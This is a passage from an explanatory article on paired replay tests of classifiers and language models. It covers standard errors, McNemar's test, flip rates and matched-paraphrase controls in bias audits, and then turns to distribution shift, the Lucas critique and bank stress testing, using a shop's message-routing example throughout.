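Another random thousand of last spring's messages would have given a slightly different fall. The standard error is the typical size of such chance differences. If the owner had scored the originals of one thousand messages and the shortened copies of a different thousand, chance would have affected the two accuracies separately, and their variances (the squares of the standard errors) would add up:

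SE = √[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 1,000] = 1.43 percentage points.

With pairs, she can give each case a difference d, which is −1 if the edit spoils a right answer, +1 if it repairs a wrong one and 0 otherwise. Forty cases get −1 and ten get +1, so d averages −0.03, and

SE = √[(0.050 − 0.03²) / 1,000] = 0.70 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. For the fall, that interval is 1.6 to 4.4 points using the pairs, and it would have been 0.2 to 5.8 points using separate samples. To match the precision of the pairs, she would have needed about four times as many cases in each separate sample (0.2031/0.0491 = 4.1).

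Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the gain for two models that answer the same questions, and the algebra is the same for one model that reads two versions of a message:

Var(paired) = Var(separate) − 2 Cov(s, s′) / n,

where s is the score on the original and s′ the score on the copy. Some messages are hard to route however the customer words them, so the two scores tend to be high or low together and the covariance is positive. Subtracting each original's score from its copy's removes most of this variation in difficulty.

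Pairing does not reduce the standard error when the two scores are unrelated. With the same accuracies, 117 of the 900 right answers would turn wrong and 87 of the 100 wrong ones would turn right. Accuracy would still fall by three points, but 204 cases would have changed instead of 50, and the standard error would be 1.43 points again. This could happen with a language model that was equally likely to make a mistake on every message, since a right answer to the original would not help predict whether the model would answer the copy correctly.

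Real comparisons fall in between. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that pairing usually reduces the variance to about p(1 − p) per question, where p is a model's accuracy, which is roughly half the variance from separate samples. The shop's variance is lower, at 0.049 against 0.09, as one would expect when the same classifier reads two versions of the same message.

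The owner can use the variance V of d to plan the test. Miller gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ at the usual 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² V / δ².

Detecting a fall of three points takes about 430 pairs, or about 1,770 messages per sample with two separate samples instead of pairs. If 5% of cases still changed but the net fall was only one point, detecting it would take about 3,900 pairs.

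These formulas assume that the cases are independent. If her thousand messages were really 250 groups of four near-identical messages, and the classifier always treated the messages in each group alike, the standard error would double to 1.40 points. Miller recommends adding up the differences within each group before calculating the variance. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. The shop should group messages by customer, and perhaps by incident, since one late lorry can produce fifty similar complaints.

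### The fifty cases that changed

In 950 cases, the edit made no difference to whether the classifier was right. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, ignores them and looks only at the other 50. If shortening did as much good as harm, each of these would be equally likely to have gone either way, like the toss of a coin. With b cases that turned wrong and c that turned right,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (40 − 10) / √50 = 4.24.

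Fifty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 about once in 42,000 tries. A split of 28 to 22 would give z = 0.85, which is well within the range expected by chance.

The formula is an approximation, and several versions of the test exist for small numbers. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares versions using results from 21 children whose airways doctors tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had over-reactive airways only after the transplant, and one had them only before. The exact test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities, gives a p-value of 0.070. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from that figure and gives 0.039, so only the mid-p result is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

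Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version of McNemar's test. Across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, its false alarm rate never exceeded 5%. The exact test was so conservative that its false alarm rate averaged 2%, and it missed real differences. The approximate formula's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.4%.

The test shows whether the alteration causes more errors than it corrects, but not how much accuracy falls. Forty new errors against ten corrections give the same z whether the shop replayed 1,000 messages or 100,000, but with 100,000 messages accuracy falls by only 0.03 percentage points. The owner should therefore report the fall and its interval along with the test.

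### What the average hides

Accuracy doesn't reflect new errors that are offset by corrections, or flips from one wrong department to another. If 15 of the 90 messages that the classifier misrouted both times went to a different wrong department, 65 messages changed destination in total, and the flip rate is 6.5%.

Average accuracy can stay the same while accuracy on individual questions changes substantially. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight language models on questions preceded by made-up words totaling about 10,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice academic questions, changed by 0.0 points. But its chance of answering a given question correctly rose or fell by 4.3 points on average, and it fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. On GPQA, a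 set of difficult science questions, Mistral-Large-3's accuracy fell by 3 points overall and by 53 points on the worst-affected tenth.

To measure the effect of the made-up words, Zhang and colleagues had to run each question 20 times with them and 20 times without. Absolute changes in accuracy can't cancel out, so chance alone produces a positive figure. If a model gets an unaltered question right half the time, its accuracy will differ by about 13 points on average between two sets of 20 runs. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by resampling the answers to the unaltered questions, then subtracted it.

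The fragile questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero, and the tenth of questions whose results worsened most in one model barely overlapped with the same tenth in another. A shop that replaces its model therefore can't reuse the old model's list of fragile messages. A model's results were somewhat more likely to change on questions it was unsure about beforehand (a correlation of 0.21), but its uncertainty barely predicted the direction of the change.

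*ReverseMath* (2026) also reports changes in both directions after reversing each maths problem so that its original answer becomes part of the question. A team that keeps only the two averages can't find these cases later, so the record should include the result for every pair.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise only for the messages and edits that the owner replayed, not for next year's messages. It also can't show which part of an edit caused the harm. A shortened message is usually also less polite than its original and puts its facts in a different order, and the classifier may be reacting to any of these changes.

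### A gender swap and a paraphrase

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows that a flip rate can be misleading when read alone. The researchers took 919 exam-style diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't matter and swapped the gender, for example by changing "he" to "she". An 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When the researchers instead had another model paraphrase one sentence of each question, the same model changed its answer on 14.1%. The 0.8-point gap could easily be chance, so the 14.9% alone isn't strong evidence of gender bias. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

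They then re-examined a published result. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) altered descriptions of patients and asked four language models and a group of medical students three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed tests or other resources. Some edits swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others made the writing hesitant ("maybe", "sort of") or colourful ("wow", "really"). Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style affected the models more than the humans.

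The evidence for this was mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other:

MI = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where a is the answer to the original and b the answer to the copy. Low values are supposed to indicate unstable decisions. But the measure also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose a model recommends tests for 99 patients in 100 and never changes its mind. Its mutual information is 0.06, using natural logarithms. A medical student who recommends tests for half the patients and changes one answer in ten scores 0.37, and so looks far more stable than a model that never flips. The models in the study rarely recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended resources, so a comparison with the students on this measure was likely to make the models look unstable.

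Yang and colleagues raise a more general objection, which applies to any altered text. An edit that changes a patient's gender in a description might turn "28M" into "28F", replace every pronoun or add the sentence "the patient is a woman", and each of these also changes the text's length, rhythm and rarity. In causal inference, such an edit is called a compound treatment, and "the effect of gender" has no single value unless all the ways of writing it have the same effect. A test can therefore measure the effect of a particular edit, but testers need something to compare that effect with before they can attribute it to gender.

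### Matching the harmless edit

Their remedy is to make a second altered copy of each case with a harmless edit. If that edit is only a light paraphrase, a heavy edit compared with it would look harmful merely because it changed more text. When a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered paraphrased versions, its answers to the question about managing at home flipped in 6% of cases with a twentieth of the tokens changed and in 14% with three-fifths changed.

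They therefore counted the tokens that each targeted edit changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed the same share of tokens, to within half a percentage point. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts. If none was close enough, the program usually used the closest one that didn't change too large a share. In one patient's post about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changed 1 token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase changed "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache".

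The reanalysis covered 100 of the descriptions and ran 120 tests, combining four edits, three questions, five measures of change and two Llama models. To limit false alarms, the researchers divided the usual 5% threshold by 12, the number of tests in each group. Only five results were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. In the largest of these, the flip rate was 17 points higher than for the matching paraphrases. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

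The strength of these null results depends partly on the sample size. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, a gender swap flips ten that the paraphrase doesn't, and the paraphrase flips five that the swap doesn't. The difference of 5 points has a standard error of 3.8 points, and the swap would have to exceed the paraphrase by about 10 points to pass the corrected threshold. The flip-rate tests could therefore have missed a moderate gender effect, though more sensitive measures based on the models' probabilities showed none either. Yang and colleagues conclude only that the effects are indistinguishable from those of paraphrasing, and they didn't test the other two models in the original study.

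For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases fell within the matching tolerance. Matching often failed for the hesitant and colourful versions, which typically changed more than half of the tokens. Most of the paraphrases for these versions changed too little text, which made it easier for the style edits to stand out. This strengthens the finding that hesitant language had no special effect and slightly weakens the finding about colourful language.

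The harmless edit chosen for comparison can determine whether another edit appears to have a significant effect. Yang and colleagues also tried adding "A family member came with me to the appointment" to every description. Compared with this much lighter edit, both style edits had significant effects on several measures, but the gender edits still had none.

A test that finds no effect may be too weak to detect one, so the researchers also tried it where they expected an effect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model's answer changed in 87% of cases, far above the baseline. Raising the patient's age by a year had almost no effect on the answer.

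They also found real gender bias in a different task. They gave two models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked which profession each person had. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, and changing it to male raised them by the same amount. If a model had considered the two professions equally likely, the change to female would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. The models were usually much more certain, so few answers changed, and the flip rate was less than one percentage point higher than for paraphrases.

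The test could detect such a small effect because it used thousands of cases and took account of direction. It fitted

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the change in log-odds and dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. A paraphrase pushes some answers up and others down, so its effects largely cancel, while a bias pushes them the same way each time and shows up in β.

This matters for the medical results too. Suppose the paraphrases and the gender swaps each flip 15% of answers, but the paraphrases flip them both ways while the swaps nearly always make a woman's case less urgent. The flip rates are equal, yet the model is biased. A test that compares only the sizes of the changes can miss this, so a test for bias should also compare their directions. The same reservation applies to the researchers' reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of hypothetical decisions about people of different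 ages, races and genders. Describing the applicant as Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a "yes" by a full unit on average. None of the 14 demographic changes stood out from the matching paraphrases, but those tests did not account for direction.

Another harmless edit is to insert a neutral word. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted a single word in the same place in each text. In one task, the average F1 of five models rose by 2.5 points with "White" and by 10.2 points with "Black", but fell by 0.8 points with the neutral word "standing", so adding a word doesn't by itself explain the demographic effect. The control is closely matched, but it uses only one neutral word. Presenting the two versions side by side can also distort the comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers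 and patients who differed only in name. When the models ranked candidates side by side, their preference for whoever came first was as large as any demographic effect in the study. A replay test avoids this by sending the original and the copy in separate requests.

If the owner only wants to forecast accuracy on shortened messages, she can use the three-point fall whatever its cause, and she doesn't need a harmless edit. If she wants to know whether brevity is the problem, she also needs a harmless edit for comparison, with each message reworded at its original length and about as many words changed. Suppose 40 messages flip only when shortened and 15 only when reworded. McNemar's test on these 55 gives z = 25/√55 = 3.4, which is good evidence that shortening has an effect beyond that of rewording. If the counts were similar, adding short messages to the training data might be the wrong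 repair, because the classifier would be sensitive to wording in general.

### Flips and probabilities

A flip rate counts only the answers that cross a boundary. If the probability the classifier gives to billing falls from 95% to 85%, the message still goes to billing and nothing registers. If it falls from 55% to 45% and returns takes the rest, the message flips. Two common measures use the whole set of probabilities. With P for the original and Q for the copy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

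KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)],

summed over the possible answers k. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the same whichever version comes first and, with logarithms to base 2, ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1. The fall from 95% to 85% gives a JSD of 0.021, and the fall from 55% to 45% gives 0.007. The flip rate misses the first fall, even though its JSD is larger.

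This makes the probability measures much better at detecting that a model has reacted at all. Yang and colleagues simulated shifts of known size in the models' probabilities. For the question about resources, which the smaller model had answered "yes" for 99 of 100 patients, mutual information didn't detect a shift of any size, but KL and JSD did. With 1,724 biographies instead of 4,472, the smaller model's excess of flips was no longer significant, but its shift in probabilities still was.

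A customer whose message still goes to billing doesn't notice that the classifier has become less sure, so the owner should count flips to estimate how many customers a change affects. She can use the probabilities to predict whether a slightly harsher edit would cause more flips. The four-way classifier produces probabilities with every answer, but some language model providers don't release them, and for free text the probability of the next token is a poor guide to the meaning of the whole reply.

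### When the model's answers vary by themselves

The shop's classifier always gives the same answer for the same message, so its flips can't come from randomness in the model. Suppose the shop instead used a language model that sent a particular complaint to billing 60% of the time and to returns 40%. Two runs on the unedited complaint would disagree 48% of the time. Comparing the majority answers from two sets of three runs would barely help, since they would still disagree 46% of the time.

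A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. *BiAxisBias* (2026) sent models the same yes-or-no questions three times as a control, and the answers varied on 20 of 320 items. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on a small Llama model and recorded whether it refused. On average, a single run matched the majority result for 92.5% of prompts. Two single runs of the same prompt could therefore disagree up to 15% of the time, about as often as the gender swap changed the medical answers. According to the study, 95% agreement requires at least three runs per prompt.

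If the owner cares about the average effect, she can let the randomness cancel out over many cases and runs. Miller gives the variance of the paired difference with K runs of each version:

Var = (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / n.

Here ω² is the variance of the edit's true effect across cases, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average run-to-run variances of the original and the copy. Suppose all three are 0.02 and she replays 1,000 cases. The standard error is then 0.77 points with one run of each version, 0.58 with three and 0.49 with ten, and more runs would not bring it below 0.45.

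Running each version three times on 1,000 cases takes 6,000 model calls. The same number of calls would cover 3,000 cases with one run of each version, giving a standard error of 0.45 points. It is therefore better to use the calls on new cases, but new cases also cost money to rewrite and check. With these variances, the best number of runs per version, K, is the square root of c/r, where c is the cost of preparing one more case and r is the cost of one model call. If preparing a case costs as much as nine calls, she should run each version three times.

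Published advice on repeated runs can look contradictory because it concerns different quantities. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval for the typical model's score by only 14%, because most of the uncertainty came from which problems were in the set. They still recommend two or three runs as a pilot, since one run isn't enough to tell how much of the variation is chance.

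That result applies to a single model's score. Pairing removes most of the variation in difficulty, so random variation between runs makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. Wang found that it typically accounts for more than half of the variance in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 8 points to reach significance in a paired test with one run each. Averaging over many runs lowers this to 2 to 4 points.

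Repeated runs of the same case don't count as extra cases. In the study of programming problems, treating five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 separate results made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems of the same kind. The interval was also about twice as wide as it should have been for those 99 problems, where the only uncertainty comes from the model's randomness. The owner should average the runs within each case and then compare the averages across cases.

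A tester who measures run-to-run variation still needs a harmless edit for comparison. Yang and colleagues also compared each medical edit with the model's own variation, using ten answers to each version. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than chance would explain, but 12 of those didn't stand out from the matching paraphrases. Part of the gap comes from differences between the two tests, and the researchers don't estimate how much. But almost any rewording can change a language model's answers by more than its run-to-run variation, so a tester who controls only for randomness will tend to find an effect whatever the edit.

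A tester can also remove much of the randomness from the comparison. When a language model chooses its next token, software can add a random number to the log-probability of every candidate and take the largest total. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses the same random numbers for two models, and a tester can likewise reuse them for the original and the copy. If the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged, the two answers agree every time, even on the complaint that splits 60 to 40. Setting the same seed for both runs is not enough, according to *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), because the two inputs can differ in length. The tester needs control of the sampling software, which she has for a model on her own machines but not for most commercial services.

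Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero for the test unless the deployed model also runs that way. At zero, the model would send the 60-to-40 complaint to billing every time, so the test would miss that the deployed model sends two in five customers with this complaint to returns.

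## Whether the same cases would still arise after the shift

In the owner's test, accuracy on last spring's messages fell from 90% to 87%. If she treats this three-point drop as a forecast for the app, she is making the recurrence assumption, which is that next year's phone users will be last spring's customers with the same problems and will differ only in how they type. Even if nobody reacts to the classifier's answers, the forecast can be wrong, because people react to the app itself and because other things change while the shop is releasing it.

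### When the test and the forecast agree

Each case has a part s that the shift changes and a remainder r that the test leaves alone. For the shop, s is how the customer types, and r is everything else, including who she is, what she ordered and what went wrong. The test replaces s with the phone style s′ and keeps the old r.

Let p_old(r) be how often each r occurred last spring, and a(r) the share of altered copies with that r on which the classifier gives the answer the owner fixed as correct. The test estimates

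T = Σ p_old(r) a(r).

After the release, phone messages will bring each r with some new frequency p_new(r | s′). The classifier will be right on a share b(r) of them, judged by the department that really turns out to be correct. Its accuracy on phone messages will be

N = Σ p_new(r | s′) b(r).

The difference N − T is the sum of two errors:

mix error = Σ [p_new(r | s′) − p_old(r)] a(r)

answer error = Σ p_new(r | s′) [b(r) − a(r)].

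The forecast is right exactly when the two add up to zero. Under the recurrence assumption, both are zero because phone messages have the same mix of customers and problems as last spring's messages, and each one belongs in the department the owner assigned to its copy.

That is more than she needs. If the classifier does equally well on customers from Leeds and from Bristol, the app can bring in any number of people from Leeds without affecting the forecast. The two errors can also cancel out, but she couldn't tell if they had.

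The condition applies to the mix among phone messages, p_new(r | s′), not among all messages. Even if the shop kept the same customers with the same problems, the test would be off if they used the phone for some problems and the computer for others.

### Different cases arrive

Suppose the app sometimes goes down, and 30% of phone messages turn out to be about outages. The shop had no app last spring, so its reference data contain no such message. The classifier sends 70% of them to technical help, where they belong, and most of the rest to billing because they mention a payment. On the other phone messages it does as well as it did on the shortened copies. Its accuracy on phone traffic is

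0.70 × 87% + 0.30 × 70% = 81.9%.

Accuracy on messages that don't come from computers is 8.1 points below the original 90%, whereas the test showed a fall of 3 points. If half of the shop's messages still come from computers and the classifier still gets 90% of those right, accuracy over all messages falls by about 4 points.

The actual result lies far outside the owner's 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.4 points, which accounts only for random variation in which of last spring's messages were sampled. Sampling 100,000 messages would have narrowed the interval to between 2.9 and 3.1 points, making her more confident in a forecast that was just as wrong.

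The missing 5.1 points equal the share of new cases times the gap in accuracy, 0.30 × (87 − 70). A new kind of message therefore substantially lowers overall accuracy only if it is both common and hard. Outages would lower it by a third of a point if they made up 2% of the phone traffic, and not at all if they made up 30% but the classifier handled them as well as everything else.

The test can also overstate the harm. Suppose 60% of last spring's messages were simple questions and 40% were complicated complaints, and the classifier did as follows:

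| | Simple questions | Complicated complaints | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 96% | 81% | 90% |
| Accuracy on shortened copies | 95% | 75% | 87% |

There are no outages this time, and half of all messages now come from phones. But customers ask simple questions on the phone and wait until they are at a desk to write a complicated complaint, so 90% of phone messages are simple. The classifier gets 93% of phone messages right (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75). Of the messages from computers, 70% are now complicated, and the classifier gets 85.5% of all computer messages right. Overall accuracy is 89.25%, a fall of 0.75 points. The owner would have expected a fall of 1.5 points from the test, half of three, because she shortened complicated complaints that customers would not have sent from a phone.

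Comparing 93% on phones with last spring's 90% would also make it look as if phone typing helps the classifier, when it makes both kinds of message harder to route.

### Other features move with the changed one

Sometimes the same customer writes about the same problem, but other details of the case change along with the typing. For example, the shop's classifier may also use the customer's number of open orders. If people who shop on their phones place small orders more often, that number rises when customers start using the app, and a copy that changes the typing but keeps the old count describes a customer the shop will seldom see.

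Banks have dealt with this problem for decades because prices move together. Opdyke (2025) argues in *Beating the Correlation Breakdown* that the way assets move together can matter more for a portfolio's results than all the other parameters of a risk model combined. A stress test estimates the loss from an unlikely but possible event, and *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), a handbook for risk managers distributed by the financial data company MSCI, shows how the result depends on the treatment of the prices that the test doesn't directly change.

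The investor in its example has $3,000, split equally between the Brazilian, Indonesian and Polish stock markets, and wants to know what she would lose if all three currencies fell by 10%. The simple test changes the exchange rates and leaves share prices where they are, just as the owner changes the typing and leaves the order count. Each holding loses $100. But share prices in these countries tend to fall along with the currency, so the handbook also moves them by their expected response. With one currency and one share index,

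expected change in shares = β × change in currency, where β = Cov(shares, currency) / Var(currency).

For Indonesia β is about 0.2, so a 10% fall in the rupiah goes with a 2% fall in share prices. With several currencies at once, the same idea gives

E[r₁ | r₂] = Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ r₂,

where r₂ holds the currency moves the investor has chosen, r₁ the share moves she hasn't, Σ₁₂ the covariances between the two groups and Σ₂₂ those among the currencies.

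| Holding | Expected move in shares | Loss with shares left still | Loss with shares moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −8.2% | $100 | $174 |
| Indonesia | −1.8% | $100 | $116 |
| Poland | −0.6% | $100 | $105 |
| Total | | $300 | $396 |

Holding the shares fixed understates the loss by about a quarter. The practice of moving the other prices too goes back to Kupiec (1998), *Stress Testing in a Value at Risk Framework*, which uses their whole conditional distribution, including both the expected moves and the remaining uncertainty. Kupiec reports that the resulting loss estimates are substantially more accurate than those financial institutions commonly used. The Basel Committee's *Messages from the academic literature on risk measurement for the trading book*, a review for bank regulators, reports that Breuer and colleagues showed in 2009 that, of the treatments in the literature, setting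 the other prices to their conditional expected values gives the most plausible scenario. It also reports that in Kupiec's own tests on currency portfolios during the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, losses very rarely exceeded the estimates.

The method relies on past covariances, which may not hold in a crisis. In the summer of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt, the zloty lost about 10% and Polish shares lost about a third of their value. In the handbook's historical scenario for those two months, the Polish holding loses $402, compared with $105 in the test above. The scenarios aren't equivalent, because the other two currencies moved quite differently in 1998, but the gap is too large to ignore. Kim and Finger therefore treat markets as having ordinary days and rarer "hectic" ones, each with its own correlations, and use the hectic ones for the stress test (*A stress test to incorporate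 correlation breakdown*, 2000).

Kupiec's results suggest that this is often unnecessary. A higher correlation in a crisis does not prove that the link between two prices has changed. Suppose two prices have a correlation of 0.5 and the variance of the first quadruples. The correlation rises to 0.76 even if β, the average change in the second price per unit change in the first, stays the same, because more of the second price's movement now comes from the first. To check whether an old relationship still holds, a tester should therefore compare β's rather than correlations.

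### The link from inputs to outcomes changes

The answer error arises when the same message belongs in a different department after the release, which is a concept shift. Customers can cause this shift just by using the app sensibly, even if the shop's rules stay the same.

Suppose the app shows customers where their parcels are. Last spring, people who wrote "where's my parcel" didn't know, and the message belonged in deliveries. App users can check, so they mostly send that message when the app shows "delivered" but the parcel isn't there. The shop refunds such parcels, so the message now belongs in billing. The owner's copies still label it deliveries, which is also what the classifier learned from messages sent before customers could track their parcels.

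The classic statement of this problem is Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Economists at the time were estimating equations for how households and firms behave and then running them under a different tax or inflation policy to see what would happen. In Lucas's notation the economy follows

y₍t+1₎ = F(y₍t₎, x₍t₎, θ, ε₍t₎),

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy, ε random shocks and θ the parameters that economists estimate from past data. The simulation changes x and keeps θ. Lucas objects that θ summarises decisions people made in the light of what they expected, and a new policy changes what they expect, so θ changes as well.

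One of the paper's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated its effect as though firms believed every change in the credit would be permanent. But governments often want a temporary credit, so that firms hurry to buy while it lasts. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value a year, and the firm pays 14% a year for capital. Without a credit, a year's use costs the firm $114 − $85 = $29, because it can then sell the machine for $85. A permanent 10% credit cuts the price to $90 but also cuts the resale value, since next year's buyers get the credit too. A year's use now costs $102.60 − $76.50 = $26.10, a saving of $2.90.

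If firms know that the credit will be gone next year, the machine they bought for $90 will resell at the full $85, and a year's use costs only $17.60. Firms also hold back while there is no credit if they expect one soon, because a machine bought at full price would then lose value the moment the credit came in. With a credit that firms always expect next year when it is off and never expect to last when it is on, a year's use costs $37.50 without it and $17.60 with it. Introducing the credit then changes the cost by $19.90 instead of $2.90, or about seven times as much. Lucas's general formula for this ratio is

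(2 + c − δ) / (c + δ),

where c is the cost of capital and δ the rate at which machines lose value. For a more realistic credit, off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5.

Estimating the old equation more precisely would not have helped, since its parameters described firms with different expectations. Lucas accepts that the models of the time forecast the next few quarters well, but argues that this is no evidence that their simulations of a new policy are accurate. Similarly, if the owner's classifier has been right 90% of the time for two years, that shows only that it works for customers who don't have the app. The direction of the error generally can't be predicted. In Lucas's example of a steadily growing supplement to people's incomes, the old equation can forecast too much extra spending or too little, and the error doesn't disappear with time.

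The critique also applies to Kupiec's method, because β is estimated from past behaviour. The method should work best when the change has a familiar cause, such as a currency falling for the usual reasons, and worst when a government or a shop does something new.

Lucas's remedy is to estimate how θ varies with the policy. This requires data from several policies, and people have to understand the policy they are under, because otherwise the forecaster can't know what they expect. A shop that had already released its app in two other countries could use the messages from there to learn how a release changes what customers mean, but a shop releasing its first app has data from only one policy.

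### Remedies

If the problem is the mix of cases, the owner can reweight the old ones. In the example with simple and complicated messages, she might already know from visitors who use the shop's website on their phones that 90% of phone messages are simple. She gives each simple message a weight of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and each complicated one a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The weighted accuracy of the copies is 93%, the right figure for phone traffic. She should reweight the computer messages separately, since their mix has changed too.

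Weighting makes the estimate less precise because a few cases count for more than the others. As a rule of thumb, when the weights average 1, the effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the average squared weight. Here that is 1,000/1.375, or about 730 cases. More extreme weights reduce precision much more.

The weights can't correct differences within each kind of message or add outage messages. Leest and colleagues state the first limit for their own population weights.

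If other features move with the typing, she can move them too, in the way Kupiec moves share prices. For a numerical feature, each copy gets

r′ = r + β(s′ − s),

which shifts everybody by the expected response but keeps whatever is particular to the case, the u of the three-step procedure.

The right β depends on why s changes. If the streaming service moves its free subscribers to the paid plan, each copy should gain only the listening that the plan causes, not the whole gap in listening between paid and free subscribers. If the share of paid subscribers is rising because more keen listeners are signing up, the service should keep each subscriber's listening unchanged and give keen listeners more weight.

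A tester can also use past data to find copies that make no sense. Glasserman, Kang and Kang, in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, estimate the most likely values of other variables when one is stressed, to judge whether a combination is plausible. The owner could look up how often real short messages in her archive come from customers with nine open orders. If they almost never do, she should look at those copies before counting them. A rare combination may be a mistake in the copy, but it may also be one that the app will make common.

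If new kinds of case will arrive, she has to add them. Outage messages could come from the days when the website was down, from people trying an early version of the app, or from her staff, who could write some. She scores them separately and combines the results as

accuracy = (1 − q) × 87% + q × a,

where q is the share of outage messages and a the classifier's accuracy on them. This assumes that her outage messages resemble the real ones and that she knows q. She doesn't, so she should calculate the result for a range of values:

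| Share about outages | 50% right on them | 70% right on them | 90% right on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| 30% | 75.9% | 81.9% | 87.9% |
| 50% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 88.5% |

With 300 outage messages, she could measure the classifier's accuracy on them to within about five points either way. At a 30% share, that error would move the overall figure by only about 1.5 points. Changing the share from 10% to 50% would move it by nearly seven points, so she would do better to estimate how often the app will fail than to collect more outage messages. Neither would matter much if the table had only the last column.

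Even without any outage messages to test on, she can put bounds on the classifier's accuracy on phone traffic. With outage messages at 30% of that traffic, accuracy lies between 60.9%, if the classifier gets all of them wrong, and 90.9%, if it gets all of them right. That range is too wide to be useful here. But if she needs at least 85% accuracy on phone messages and outage messages make up no more than 2.3% of them, the classifier meets the requirement even if it gets every outage message wrong.

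The age of the reference data matters too. Banks also have to choose how far back to go when they apply past price changes to the investments they hold today. According to the MSCI handbook, a long history may include days from a market that no longer works the same way, while a short one gives too few days for a reliable estimate. For a forecast of a day or a week, the handbook recommends the shortest history that is still long enough. The owner can likewise use last spring's messages instead of the full two years, provided she has enough of the rare kinds. Using recent messages reduces differences that built up before the test, but it can't remove a difference that starts with the release.

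### What a conditional answer is good for

The owner could also skip the forecast and report only that accuracy fell by three points when last spring's messages were rewritten in phone style with everything else kept the same. That statement is correct whether or not outages occur, as long as the rewritten messages and their expected answers are sound.

For some purposes, the replay result is more useful than a correct forecast. Suppose the app comes out and the classifier gets 81.9% of phone messages right. She can't tell from that total what to fix. The replay result shows that about 3 points of the 8.1-point drop come from the way people type and about 5.1 from outage messages, so she should first teach the classifier to recognise outages. Replay is also more useful for choosing between two classifiers that differ mainly in how they handle short messages, because she wants the mix of problems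 to stay fixed.

Economists use similar terms for the two questions. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, distinguishes a counterfactual (what would happen under some policy) from a forecast (what will happen), and argues that modelling how policymakers choose can improve the forecast. The shop likewise chooses when to release its app. If it picks November to catch the Christmas trade, the first phone messages will arrive along with many questions about late presents. A forecast has to include that overlap, though the counterfactual can ignore it.

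A conditional answer has a serious weakness if the condition is unlikely or nobody knows how likely it is. In *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing*, Berkowitz (1999) criticises banks' stress tests because, without a probability for the scenario, a manager can't tell how much weight to give the result. Likewise, a manager who hears that outages could bring accuracy down to 68.5% doesn't know whether to delay the app. Berkowitz proposes giving each scenario a probability and combining the results with the ordinary risk model.

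The owner could do the same with the table above. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that outages make up 10% of phone messages, a 30% chance that they make up 30%, and a 20% chance that they make up half. If the classifier gets 70% of outage messages right, she should expect an accuracy of

0.5 × 85.3% + 0.3 × 81.9% + 0.2 × 78.5% = 82.9%.

Her probabilities are guesses. The Basel Committee acknowledges in its review that the choice of scenarios will always be subjective, but argues that having to assign probabilities imposes some discipline. It at least gives the people who run the app a specific number to dispute. Because she kept the results for each kind of message, she can replace the guesses as soon as real traffic arrives. If 40% of the first month's phone messages are about outages, the formula gives 80.2% without another replay.

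## When the case would have responded differently

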